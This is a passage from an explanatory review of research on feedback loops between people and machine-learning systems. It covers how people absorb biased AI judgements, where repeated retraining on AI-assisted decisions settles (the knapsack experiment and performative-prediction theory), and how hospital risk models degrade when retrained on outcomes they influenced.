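Participants who worked with the network saw answers that were more biased than the human answers other participants saw, and they also believed that the answers came from an AI. To separate these two influences, Glickman and Sharot added two groups of 50 and misinformed them about their partner. One group saw the network's answers but thought that another participant had given them. The other saw human answers but thought that an AI had given them.

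| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Average rise in "more sad" first answers | Switched when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| Network | Human | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| Human | AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| Human | Human | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11.3% |

The label had a large effect on whether people switched their answers. When they thought a disagreeing partner was an AI, they switched about a third of the time, almost regardless of the answers' real source. The source mattered more for the bias in their first answers. People who saw human answers labelled as AI switched nearly as often as those who worked with the real network, but their own judgement shifted less than half as much. How often a doctor accepts a tool's suggestions may therefore be a poor guide to how much the tool is changing the doctor's judgement.

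The group that saw human answers under an AI label still became more biased over time, from 49.0% "more sad" answers in the first block to 54.6% in the last. So the label alone made participants more likely to pick up a slight human bias. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants believed the AI was better at the task than people. Given that belief, it was reasonable to learn from the AI, and their mistake was to trust one that was wrong in a consistent direction.

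### Accurate, biased and noisy algorithms

A bias can also start in the AI system, for example if its training data are unbalanced. In a second experiment, 120 people watched 100 dots move across a screen for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they did 30 more with each of three algorithms. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one overestimated it by 25 percentage points on average. The noisy one made errors of about the same average size, but in both directions.

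On each trial, participants gave their own estimate, then decided how much weight an algorithm's answer should have in a joint estimate, based on how it had done on earlier trials. They saw the algorithm's answer only at the end of the trial, so they couldn't copy it.

Working alone, people overestimated rightward movement by an average of 0.6 points. With the biased algorithm, their overestimate rose to 2.7 points, so they took on about 2 points of the algorithm's 25-point bias. In a follow-up, 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials. Their estimates shifted by 5 points on average, and the shift grew by about 1 point per block.

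The noisy algorithm was as inaccurate as the biased one, but it had no significant effect on people's bias. Its errors had no consistent direction for people to learn. If this holds more generally, a tool's error rate is a poor predictor of what its users will learn from it.

People learned from the accurate algorithm too. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 while they worked with it. When another 50 people used only the accurate algorithm for five blocks, their error fell by 3.6 points on average and kept falling from block to block. People made these estimates unaided as well, so the improvement didn't come from copying. A model that learns from its users and becomes more accurate could therefore make them more accurate.

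After the dot experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced them. They thought the accurate one had influenced them most and saw little difference between the biased and the noisy ones. Glickman and Sharot calculated that the biased algorithm had influenced people as much as the accurate one. That comparison is a little shaky, because it compares a change in lean with a change in accuracy, and one version divides by a starting lean close to zero. The comparison with the noisy algorithm is simpler, because only the biased algorithm had shifted people's lean. Participants still did not rate the biased algorithm as more influential than the noisy one.

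### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, instead of a purpose-built algorithm. Glickman and Sharot asked it for 100 portraits of a financial manager, and 85% showed white men. Men of any ethnicity make up only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States.

A hundred people took part. On each of 100 trials, they saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three ethnic groups, and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then looked at the generated portraits, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while the other half looked at abstract patterns. Afterwards, everyone repeated the task. Those who had seen the portraits chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In the other group, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

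The change is harder to call an error here, because nobody can say which of six strangers is the financial manager. The generator hadn't learned from these participants, so the experiment tests only the machine's effect on people. But it suggests that people can pick up a bias from looking at pictures for a few minutes, without asking for or getting advice.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in four experiments with 782 people. Participants chose character traits that fitted their first impressions of men's and women's faces, first alone and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes strengthened the stereotyping in people's choices. Recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed it, although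 people were less readily influenced by these. Participants could see the recommendations while they chose, so the results can't show whether their own impressions had changed.

### One turn of the loop

Glickman and Sharot write of a snowball effect in which small errors grow into much larger ones, but they measured only one turn of the loop. They did not train a new network on the second group's answers after these had shifted to 61% "more sad", so it is unknown whether the next network would have leaned further than 65%. It could have, because those answers leaned more strongly than the original ones. But the label test shows that the outcome also depends on how noisy the answers are, and working with the network may have made people's answers more consistent. Finding out what happens when developers keep retraining a model on decisions it has influenced would take a separate experiment.

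*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop with many rounds, but only between machines. Language models recommended songs one after another, and each model saw how many recommendations every song already had. Early favourites, which arose partly by chance, pulled later choices away from what the same models preferred when they chose independently. When only the counts were visible, this departure was on average about nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people. The people had different songs and a somewhat different task, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The models were also not retrained between rounds. The result supports the idea that models can enlarge small early differences more than people do, but it doesn't show what happens when people and a model take turns.

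The emotion experiment also measured only the average bias, and a person and a network with the same average bias can still misjudge different sets of faces. The experiment therefore shows that their errors converged in direction, but not how often they misjudged the same sets. Measuring that would require comparing their answers set by set, for instance with error consistency, before and after people worked with the network.

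The closest later evidence on this point comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In its third experiment, 243 people classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI advised two of the three groups on 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples with 60% dark cells and right on the other 50. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without AI advice.

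People who had worked with the AI without first reading a warning that such systems make errors now misclassified 24% of the samples with 60% dark cells, compared with 6% in the group that had never had its help. The unwarned users misclassified only 2% to 6% of the other clear-cut samples, so they had taken on the AI's errors on the kind of sample it misclassified. They also tended to classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's mistake, which suggests they had learned something like a rule.

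This happened in an easy task, and participants had learned and practised the correct rule beforehand. Of those who received no warning, 81% said afterwards that they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and they put its error rate at 19% on average, close to the actual 17%. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong evidently didn't keep people from learning its errors. Participants who had read a general warning about AI errors beforehand had an error rate of 15% after the AI was switched off, which was not significantly different from that of the group without AI help.

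The researchers programmed a fixed error into the AI in this experiment, so it had learned nothing from people. They also tested participants without the AI immediately after the session with it. Glickman and Sharot likewise leave open how long their effect lasts. No independent team seems to have repeated their full chain from people to a network and back. The evidence that people keep a model's errors after they stop using it covers minutes, whereas a deployed system may go months between updates.

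## The knapsack experiment: where repeated retraining on assisted decisions settles

Glickman and Sharot's experiment covered only one turn of the loop. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) develops a theory of what happens over many turns and uses an online experiment with 1,408 people to estimate where the process would end on one task, packing a knapsack.

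### A firm that never sees the right answers

In the theory, a firm releases a model, and its staff make decisions after seeing the model's suggestions. The firm can't afford to find the right answer for each case, so it treats the assisted decisions as correct and trains the next model to reproduce them. Then it releases that model and repeats the cycle. Sühr and colleagues' example is a healthcare company, much like the hospital in the pneumonia case.

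Where this leads depends on how good people's assisted decisions are when they work with a model of a given quality. Sühr and colleagues call this relationship the collaborative characteristic function:

quality of assisted decisions = quality of the model + δ

Quality means closeness to the ground truth, which the firm doesn't know. The term δ is the amount people add to or subtract from the model's quality, and it can vary with that quality.

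The function is easiest to follow as a curve on a graph, with the model's quality on the horizontal axis and the quality of assisted decisions on the vertical axis. A 45-degree line marks the points where the two are equal. People improve on the model where the curve is above this line and make things worse where it is below. The loop starts at the first model's quality on the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve there gives the quality of the assisted decisions. If the next model reproduces those decisions perfectly, its quality equals theirs. Moving across from the curve to the 45-degree line therefore gives the next model's position on the horizontal axis, and moving up or down from there to the curve gives the quality of the next round of assisted decisions.

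If the curve is never below the line, quality can't fall from one round to the next. It must eventually stop rising, because quality has a maximum and differences too small for the firm to care about don't count in the theory. If the curve is never above the line, quality can only fall or stay the same, and it also eventually stops changing. In both cases the system reaches a stable point on the line.

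A real curve may be above the line in some places and below it in others. If it has no jumps, it must meet the line at least once, because any unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge touches the diagonal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace this argument to the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s to show that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it.

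The curve may also cross the line several times. Suppose it crosses at 50%, 70% and 90%, and that people lower the performance of models that score between 50% and 70% but raise that of models between 70% and 90%. A firm that starts with a 72% model will end up near 90%, while one that starts at 68% will fall towards 50%. The two firms' models will reproduce their staff's decisions equally well.

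If people accept every suggestion, the curve coincides with the line, and every level of quality is a stable point. The first model's errors then stay in the system however many times the firm retrains.

### Stable points and best points

The theory builds on performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced it to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data its own use produces. Retraining such a model would return the same model.

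One of their examples shows why a stable model need not be the best one. With numbers filled in, the outcome for a certain kind of case occurs 70% of the time if the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the actual rate by a fifth of a point. If the first model predicts 50%, the next one therefore predicts 70%. That raises the rate to 74%, the next prediction raises it to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the prediction matches the actual rate.

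But a model that always predicted about 83% would have a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. Although its forecasts would be too high (the outcome would occur only 77% of the time), they would also make the outcome more predictable, which would reduce the error by more than the overestimate added. Retraining would never lead to this model, because each new version fits only the data the last one produced.

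In this example, each round of retraining shrinks the distance from the stable point to a fifth of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the loss function, which scores the model's errors, is smooth and sufficiently curved, and if small changes to the model don't change the data too much. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Even when it does, it can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error.

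In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, the prediction changes the outcome itself, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower default. Sühr and colleagues changed this in their knapsack theory, where the prediction affects only the recorded answer and the right answer stays fixed. A patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, whatever the model suggests or the doctor writes down. Someone who knows the truth can therefore rank stable points by how close they are to it.

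### Packing a knapsack with a model's help

Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem because it is hard for people but has answers that researchers can check. Each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable selection without exceeding a weight limit. Each problem had 18 items. Heavier items were usually more valuable, so few stood out as both light and valuable. A computer can find the best selection, so the researchers could score every answer as a percentage of the best possible value. Filling the knapsack at random gives about 60%.

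Sühr and colleagues recruited participants online in the United Kingdom. After a tutorial and two practice problems, participants solved ten problems, with three minutes for each. The researchers excluded 119 participants who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button, which left 1,289 for the analysis.

Some participants worked alone, and the others each saw the solution of only one of six models. The models' average scores were 72%, 80%, 84%, 88%, 90% and 92%, so the six groups provide six points on the curve.

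People who worked alone under the same payment terms averaged 90.9%. Those with the weakest model averaged 89.4%, and those with the strongest averaged 92.6%. Results for the other models rose gradually between these two. A 20-point difference between models thus produced a difference of only about 3 points between their users.

The weakest model may have done some harm. Its users did 1.5 points worse than people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.147). When the researchers accounted for how long people spent on each problem, the gap was 1.3 points and statistically significant.

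Sühr and colleagues also tested whether money would improve people's answers. Everyone who averaged at least 70% received £2, and some groups earned a further 2, 10 or 20 pence for each point above that. People averaged 89.7% without this bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with it, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A quiz to make sure people understood the 10-pence bonus made no significant difference either.

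The researchers tested different bonuses only on people without a model. They infer that bonuses wouldn't shift the curve, but this assumes that bonuses would help people with a model no more than people without one. The bonuses were also small. At 10 pence a percentage point, improving from 90% to 92% over all ten problems earned an extra 20 pence.

### From the weakest model to the stable point

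A straight line through the results for the weakest and strongest models roughly shows the path a firm would follow. The table assumes that each new model's answers are exactly as good as the ones it learned from.

| Round | Model's score | Assisted people's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.8% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 92.7% |

Only the first row is a direct measurement, and the last two go slightly beyond the range that Sühr and colleagues tested. They themselves place the stable point at about 92%, because people helped by the strongest model scored only 0.5 points higher than the model did alone. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

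Nearly all the improvement comes in the first round because people were already good at the task. If they had ignored the model, they would have scored 90.9%, and a model that imitated them perfectly would have reached the same score after one round. Repeated retraining on assisted answers therefore adds only about two points over training on unaided answers. The curve could look very different for a task on which people do badly alone or rely heavily on the model.

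The stable point also depends on how performance is measured. Sühr and colleagues repeated the analysis using the share of problems solved perfectly, which was about 20% for people without a model. By this measure, people helped by a model did significantly better than the model alone for all six models, including the strongest. The curve therefore stayed above the line, with no stable point in the tested range. A firm's average solution value could nearly stop improving while its models continued to find the best solution more often.

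Real models don't reproduce their training data perfectly, which Sühr and colleagues discuss as a tilt of the 45-degree line. If each new model scored 3 percentage points below the answers it learned from, the rough straight-line curve implies that the loop would settle with the model at about 89% and assisted people at about 92%. A model can also become more accurate than the people who trained it, as the emotion-judgement network did by a small margin.

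### Answers worse than the model's

The website displayed the value of the participant's selection next to the value of the model's solution, so participants could see which was higher and submit that one. They still sometimes submitted a selection worth less than the model's, and the average number of points they lost this way grew as the models improved.

Sühr and colleagues found that people were more likely to use a model's solution when the model was better. But when people didn't use a better model's solution, their own answer was more likely to be the worse of the two. This is partly because a solution worth 92% of the maximum is harder to beat than one worth 72%.

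That doesn't explain why people submitted the worse answer when they could see both values. Some may have run out of time, since the website automatically submitted whatever was in the knapsack after three minutes. Others may have wanted to solve the problem themselves, or thought that the few pence at stake didn't justify checking again. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons.

If people had always submitted the better of the two solutions, the whole curve and its stable point would have been higher. A firm could automate this choice for knapsacks, because it can add up and compare the values without knowing the best solution, but a hospital can't do the same with two conflicting diagnoses.

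In other work, people may accept too many suggestions instead of too few. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who gains a reward for a correct decision, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and finds it an effort to work out the answer. Such a person will sensibly accept the AI's answer unless

own accuracy − AI's accuracy > cost of effort / (reward + penalty)

If the person weighs the effort at a tenth of the reward and penalty combined, they will accept answers from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are.

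If people follow this rule while the model is repeatedly retrained on their decisions, starting with a better model can lead to a worse final one. Suppose people are 90% accurate alone and follow the rule exactly. If a firm starts with a 72% accurate model, people won't trust it and will do the work themselves, so the next model will reach 90%. If the firm starts with an 82% accurate model, people will accept everything it suggests, and retraining will leave it at 82%. No experiment has tested the rule and retraining together, and real people don't know their own accuracy so precisely.

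### The same score with different mistakes

At a stable point, the person and the model can have equal scores but make different mistakes, just as they can with equal accuracy. Suppose a knapsack holds 10 kilograms and there are four items, each weighing 5 kilograms. Items A and B are worth £6 each, and items C and D are worth £5 each. The best selection is A and B, worth £12. If the person packs A and C while the model packs B and D, both selections are worth £11, or 92% of the best value, but they have no items in common.

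If the next model imitates the person perfectly, it will pack A and C too. The model and the person will then make identical errors on this problem, which the score of 92% doesn't show. Sühr and colleagues report average scores and the share of perfect solutions, but not which wrong items people and models both packed, so their results don't show whether error consistency would rise over the rounds.

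A model that gives one answer per problem also cannot imitate people perfectly if they answer the same problem differently, such as when one person packs A and C and another packs B and D. Training on many people's answers may average out individual mistakes, or it may enlarge a bias that people share, as in the emotion-judgement experiment. The knapsack theory does not determine which happens because it models only the overall quality of the answers.

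A newer theory helps to show whose errors would last. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supposes that the recorded outcome is a mixture of the model's last prediction and a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video on a recommendation site. In the simplest case, retraining follows this rule:

new prediction = α × stable signal + β × last prediction

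β measures the model's influence. If β is between 0 and 1, the first model's effect fades, and the predictions settle at α / (1 − β) times the stable signal.

In assisted decisions, the stable signal would be the judgement people make without help. Suppose a patient's true risk is 20%, doctors would estimate 30% without help, and the first model predicts 70%. If the doctors always record the midpoint between their own estimate and the model's, they record 50%. If each new model then learns to predict the last recorded estimate, the doctors record 40%, 35% and 32.5% in the next rounds, and the predictions approach 30%. Retraining removes the model's original error but keeps the error that the doctors share.

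The more people defer to the model, the more slowly its original error shrinks. If doctors give the model's estimate and their own equal weight, the error halves every round. If they gave the model 90% of the weight, the error would take 22 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its original size. This also assumes that the doctors' own estimate stays at 30%. In the emotion experiment, people's first answers shifted within a single session. If that happened here, the doctors' own estimate could absorb some of the model's original error.

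When the model's influence is so strong that β is 1 or more, the predictions don't settle under this rule. Hardt proved that developers can make them converge by penalizing large predictions. The predictions then converge to a scaled version of the stable signal, with the same pattern across cases.

### Why the firm can't tell

In the knapsack theory, a firm measures its progress by how well each model reproduces the assisted decisions. At a stable point with perfect imitation, the model matches those decisions exactly, whether they are worth 92% of the maximum or 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model generates never give a reason to replace it.

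Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found this problem in a single round of a different task. They had 410 people label themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing affordability, in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked alone and others saw labels suggested by a language model (GPT-4 or Llama). Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

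People who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they mostly reported more confidence in their answers. They also chose the suggested labels often enough to change the distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues scored the language models against these assisted labels, the same model output scored significantly higher than it did against the labels of people who had worked alone. Themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so some suggestions may have helped people notice things they had overlooked. But a developer who saw only the higher score couldn't tell how much of it came from better labels and how much from people agreeing with the model.

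Hardt shows that a firm could learn something from the sequence of its own models. In the example of the patient's risk, the predictions went from 70% to 50% to 40%, so the second change was half as large as the first. If the model's influence is constant, the firm can use that ratio to calculate β and the final value of 30% without further retraining. It can't calculate the true risk of 20% from the sequence. For that, it needs an outside check, and Sühr and colleagues suggest having external experts confirm diagnoses or following up with patients.

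### A loop inferred from separate groups

Sühr and colleagues trained all six models in the knapsack experiment on the best solutions rather than on earlier participants' answers, because running the rounds one after another would have cost more and left more room for mistakes. They then used the results from six separate groups to infer the path that repeated retraining would take. Afterwards, they trained models on the participants' answers and found that the scores of these models spanned a wide range, which included the scores of the six models in the experiment.

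However, a model trained on human answers may make the mistakes that people tend to make, and people could find those harder to spot. The real curve for these models could then be lower than the measured one. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that such models would probably follow a different path.

They also assume that each model learns only from the latest round, and that the firm obtains an answer for every case. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if developers instead retrain on their whole history of data, choosing at random among all the models so far is stable on average, however the models influence the data. The second assumption fails for a lender that learns outcomes only for the applicants it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining only on such incomplete data can end up arbitrarily far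 from the stable solution, even if the model has no influence on the outcomes.

Sühr and colleagues last revised their paper in October 2024, and nobody seems to have published a version of the experiment that runs the rounds in sequence. The closest tests have important gaps. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a tool that proposes labels for images, lets people correct them, and retrains after every five images. Over successive rounds, people accepted more proposals unchanged and spent less time on each image. An improving model could explain both changes, but so could people no longer checking carefully. The researchers tracked the model's detection performance but didn't measure whether people and the model increasingly made the same errors.

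*The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025) ran ten rounds of retraining on a digit-recognition task, with simulated human feedback that got worse as the model did. Accuracy fell from 90% to 57%. In another version, a mechanism tracked where data came from and corrected the errors, and accuracy ended at about 95%. The simulation shows that accuracy can spiral downward under the rules its designers chose, but not whether real people would behave that way.

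### When people learn as well

The knapsack theory assumes that the curve is fixed, meaning that people respond to a model of a given quality in the same way in every round. Participants solved only ten problems and didn't learn their scores until the end, so they had little chance to improve. Limited feedback is typical of the field. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human–AI decisions. Participants learned whether their decisions had been right in only six of those studies.

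*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) is a theoretical study of the reverse arrangement, in which the algorithm already knows the truth and the person learns. The algorithm chooses which information the person will see, such as which medical tests a doctor should run, instead of giving an answer. The doctor then interprets the results using beliefs that may be wrong.

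Suppose the true importance of three tests is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while the doctor believes it is 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. If the doctor's baseline estimate is right, the average squared error is the sum of two parts:

error = sum of (true importance)² over unused tests + sum of (true importance − believed importance)² over used tests

Using all three tests gives an error of 0.2525, mostly because the doctor greatly overrates the first test. Leaving out that test lowers the error to 0.0925. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore withhold the first test, even though it is the most informative.

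Over many patients, leaving out the first test can be a mistake. If the doctor learns a test's true importance after using it once, the loss from using all three tests is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. Without the first test, the loss is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns to read that test. By the third patient, using all three tests gives the lower total loss. Noti and colleagues proved that the best selection becomes more informative as the algorithm's designers give more weight to the future. It also becomes more informative when people learn faster.

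Noti and colleagues assume that people's beliefs about any test move towards the truth as they use it, so people in this theory can't pick up the algorithm's errors. A mistaken belief can persist only if the algorithm keeps working around it. In the knapsack theory, only the model learns, and it learns from answers that may be wrong. Neither theory covers people and a model that both learn, each partly from the other's mistakes.

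Some evidence suggests that the curve does move. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a pool of people who checked factual claims. Their accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first wave of the study to 82.7% in the third. By then, the form of help that had worked best earlier gave no significant benefit. If knapsack packers improved in the same way, their answers with a weak model would get better too, and the stable point would probably rise.

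People could also lose skill if they practise less. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who hand over more work when the AI performs well and whose skill declines without practice. If the amount of delegation is fixed, skill always settles at the same level. If people adjust it as they go, they can end up with either high or low skill, depending on where they start. In the model, a more capable AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely because more starting points lead to it, even though the AI's help appears beneficial for longer. The paper does not fit the model to data on real people.

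## Hospital risk models retrained on the care they influenced

A hospital model that predicts whether a patient will get worse can change the outcome it predicts, because its warning may lead doctors to treat the patient in time. The knapsack experiment didn't have this problem, since the best selection of items stayed the same whatever the model suggested. When developers retrain a hospital model of this kind, it learns from outcomes that the previous version helped cause. This can spoil the training data even if every doctor made the right decision and every record is accurate.

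### Accepted false alarms and averted outcomes

Both false and correct alarms can contaminate the training data. False alarms cause the error amplification in the pneumonia example, where the doctor accepts a wrong suggestion and records it as fact. A false alarm can also cause the outcome it predicted. If a model in an intensive care unit wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The death is recorded accurately, but the next model learns from it that patients like this one can't be saved.

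When a correct alert leads to effective treatment, it distorts the data used to retrain the model. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with similar test results, 400 would deteriorate without extra care. The model correctly estimates their risk at 40%, and the hospital sends an alert for any estimate of 30% or more. Treatment prevents half of the deteriorations, so only 200 patients get worse. When the developers retrain the model on that year's records, it learns that the risk for such patients is 20%. The alerts stop, and if doctors relied on them, more patients deteriorate again.

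| Year | Model's estimate | Alerts sent | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | No | 400 |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |

Pooling the data from all years only delays this. The first retrained model would estimate 30% and still send alerts, but after another good year the estimate would fall to about 27% and the alerts would stop.

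The same treatment makes the model look worse while it is in use. In year 1, only 20% of the alerts seem correct, although 40% would have been correct without treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* distinguishes alerts that introduce a new treatment from those that promote an existing one. If doctors would have treated some of the patients anyway, the original training data already reflect that care, and only the additional treatment distorts the model's measured performance.

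Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, point out that treatment can't change whether a patient already had a condition when the model made its prediction. Averted outcomes therefore can't distort a pneumonia detector, though accepted false alarms can. Both can distort a model that predicts deterioration. Accepted false alarms push its risk estimates up by making patients look sicker, and averted outcomes push them down by making patients look healthier. In a hospital with both problems, the average estimate could stay about right while the estimates for many individual patients became less accurate.

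A person and a model share an error only when the person accepts the model's false alarm. In the table, the first model's warnings were correct, and the doctors were right to treat. The second model is wrong, but its error doesn't come from a human mistake.

### A score that predicts its own effect

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse averted outcomes in terms of cause and effect. The first model estimates how a patient's characteristics affect the risk of a bad outcome. Once doctors see its scores, the same characteristics also affect the outcome through the score and the treatment it prompts. A new model fitted to the new outcomes therefore estimates the patient's risk while the old score is in use, but the hospital then replaces the old score with the new one.

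Suppose doctors learn from a risk score that a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission. They take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need admission. If the developers fit the next score to the drugs patients were taking at the start of the year and whether they had been admitted by the end, the drug will look safer than it is.

Liley and colleagues write repeated updating as a simple rule:

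new score = h(old score)

Here h is the actual rate of bad outcomes after doctors respond to the old score. Higher scores prompt more treatment, so h falls as the score rises, and exactly one score matches the rate it leads to. Suppose doctors treating the patients in the table adjust treatment gradually instead of waiting for an alert, and each percentage point in the score leads to treatment that lowers the actual risk by half a point. A score of 40% then lowers the actual rate to 20%. The next score is 20%, which prompts less treatment, so the rate rises to 30%. The following scores are 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they settle at about 26.7%.

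At this stable point the score is accurate, because 26.7% of patients deteriorate when doctors treat them as having that risk. But only 20% deteriorated under the first score, so never retraining would have prevented more harm, though it would also have required more treatment. Liley and colleagues show that the stable point doesn't generally minimise bad outcomes even for a fixed treatment budget.

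If each point of predicted risk prevented a full point of actual risk, the scores would alternate between 40% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues proved that scores end up alternating between two values whenever h falls by at least one point per point of predicted risk at the score that reproduces itself, unless they start at that score. Their proof requires doctors' responses to change smoothly, although the alert threshold in the table also makes the scores alternate. The proof also requires each model to fit its data perfectly and learn only from the latest round.

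Liley and colleagues constructed a case in which developers improve their fitting method, but the new risk score performs worse than the old one because treatment guided by the old score has changed the outcomes the new one has to predict. A hospital might then reject a method that would have performed better if the old score had not influenced treatment.

The simplest remedy they discuss is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. In the example with alerts, holding out 100 of the 1,000 patients would let developers estimate the untreated risk at about 40%, give or take 10 percentage points, but about 40 of those 100 patients would deteriorate instead of 20. Developers could avoid this harm by modelling the effect of treatment, but they would need to know who received it and how it changed their condition. If every patient with an alert gets the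 same treatment, the records contain no similar untreated patients for comparison.

Another option is to keep the first score and use the second only to decide on additional treatment. A patient with a first score of 40% would still get the usual care for that risk, and the second score would correctly give the remaining risk as 20%. Liley and colleagues found that this can bring all patients towards the same level of risk, but that the scores become chaotic under some assumptions.

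Doctors could make the same mistake as the retrained model if they learned only from recent outcomes. Liley and colleagues compare the problem to flu vaccination, which can seem unnecessary after a successful campaign makes flu rarer. Human and machine errors could then become more alike without doctors or the model copying each other. Liley and colleagues' theory can't show whether this happens, because it assumes that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way.

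### Simulated false alarms in intensive care

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated what happens when false alarms become recorded outcomes. They used data on 31,269 patients who had spent more than 48 hours in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, about 10% of whom had died. The models predicted death from 47 features, such as heart rate and blood test results. No doctor saw the predictions. Instead, when a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the researchers changed the patient's outcome to death in the training data, with a probability that represented how much clinicians trusted the model.

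In the main runs, the simulated clinicians trusted the model completely. The models started with a false-positive rate of 20%, meaning they predicted death for a fifth of the patients who survived, and this rate kept rising with further updates. It rose more slowly when Adam and colleagues held trust constant at a level between 50% and 90%. The clinicians' own false-positive rate, which ranged from 1% to 20%, made little difference.

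Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians whose trust fell as the model's false-positive rate rose. This slowed the damage for XGBoost but not for random forests, two methods that combine many decision trees in different ways. The researchers calculated trust from each model's false positives on the original, uncontaminated data. Updating sharply raised the random forest's alarm threshold, so it produced fewer false positives on that data, and the clinicians trusted it more even as it got worse on new patients.

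The rise in the false-positive rate also depended on how the developers updated the model. The rate rose fastest when each update made a single small adjustment based only on the newest data. Fully refitting the model to the previous year's data was also among the worst options, although earlier research on the same hospital had recommended it for keeping up with changes in record-keeping. The rate rose least when the developers added the new records to the original training data.

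### Why the usual score can miss the damage

Researchers often judge risk models by the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't change if all the scores rise together, even if many more survivors then cross the alarm threshold.

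Adam and colleagues reset the threshold after every update so that the false-positive rate in the accumulated records was 20%. A simplified example shows why this didn't help. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive, and the model raises false alarms for 180 of them, or 20%. If clinicians always follow the model, the records contain only 720 survivors. The developers set the new threshold so that the model flags 20% of these, or 144. The model also still flags patients like the original 180, so it will raise false alarms for 324 of the next 900 patients who would survive, or 36%.

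If the developers train only on the latest round and the model's ranking of patients never changes, the true false-positive rate will be 49% after the next update and 59% after the following one. The rate calculated from the records used to set the threshold will be 20% every time. The AUC won't change either, even if someone calculates it from the true outcomes.

In Adam and colleagues' simulation, logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements, kept a stable AUC over 50 updates while its false-positive rate climbed. Random forests' false-positive rate climbed too, and their AUC fell because they ranked patients less accurately. A random forest updated every year did much better than one trained on 1996–1997 data and never updated when outcomes were clean, but did worse when outcomes were contaminated.

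Adam and colleagues (2022) compared logistic regression with neural networks of up to four hidden layers. When the initial false-positive rate was 10%, the number of layers made no clear difference to how fast the models deteriorated. At 20%, the deeper networks deteriorated much faster because they could fit individual mislabelled patients more closely. Standard techniques for limiting memorisation of the training data slowed the deterioration considerably.

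A stricter alarm threshold also helped. The threshold that initially struck the best balance between catching deaths and avoiding false alarms had a false-positive rate of 19%. A stricter one, with a rate of 9%, struck a slightly worse balance at first but performed better on average after 2002. More frequent updates did extra harm if developers discarded old data as new data arrived, but not if they kept all of it.

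### What human corrections and data cleaning can do

In one set of runs in the 2022 study, Adam and colleagues compared two models. The first raised false alarms for 20% of survivors, and people corrected half of those alarms. The second raised false alarms for 10% of survivors, and no one corrected them. Both models initially added about the same number of errors to the records, but the first deteriorated much less.

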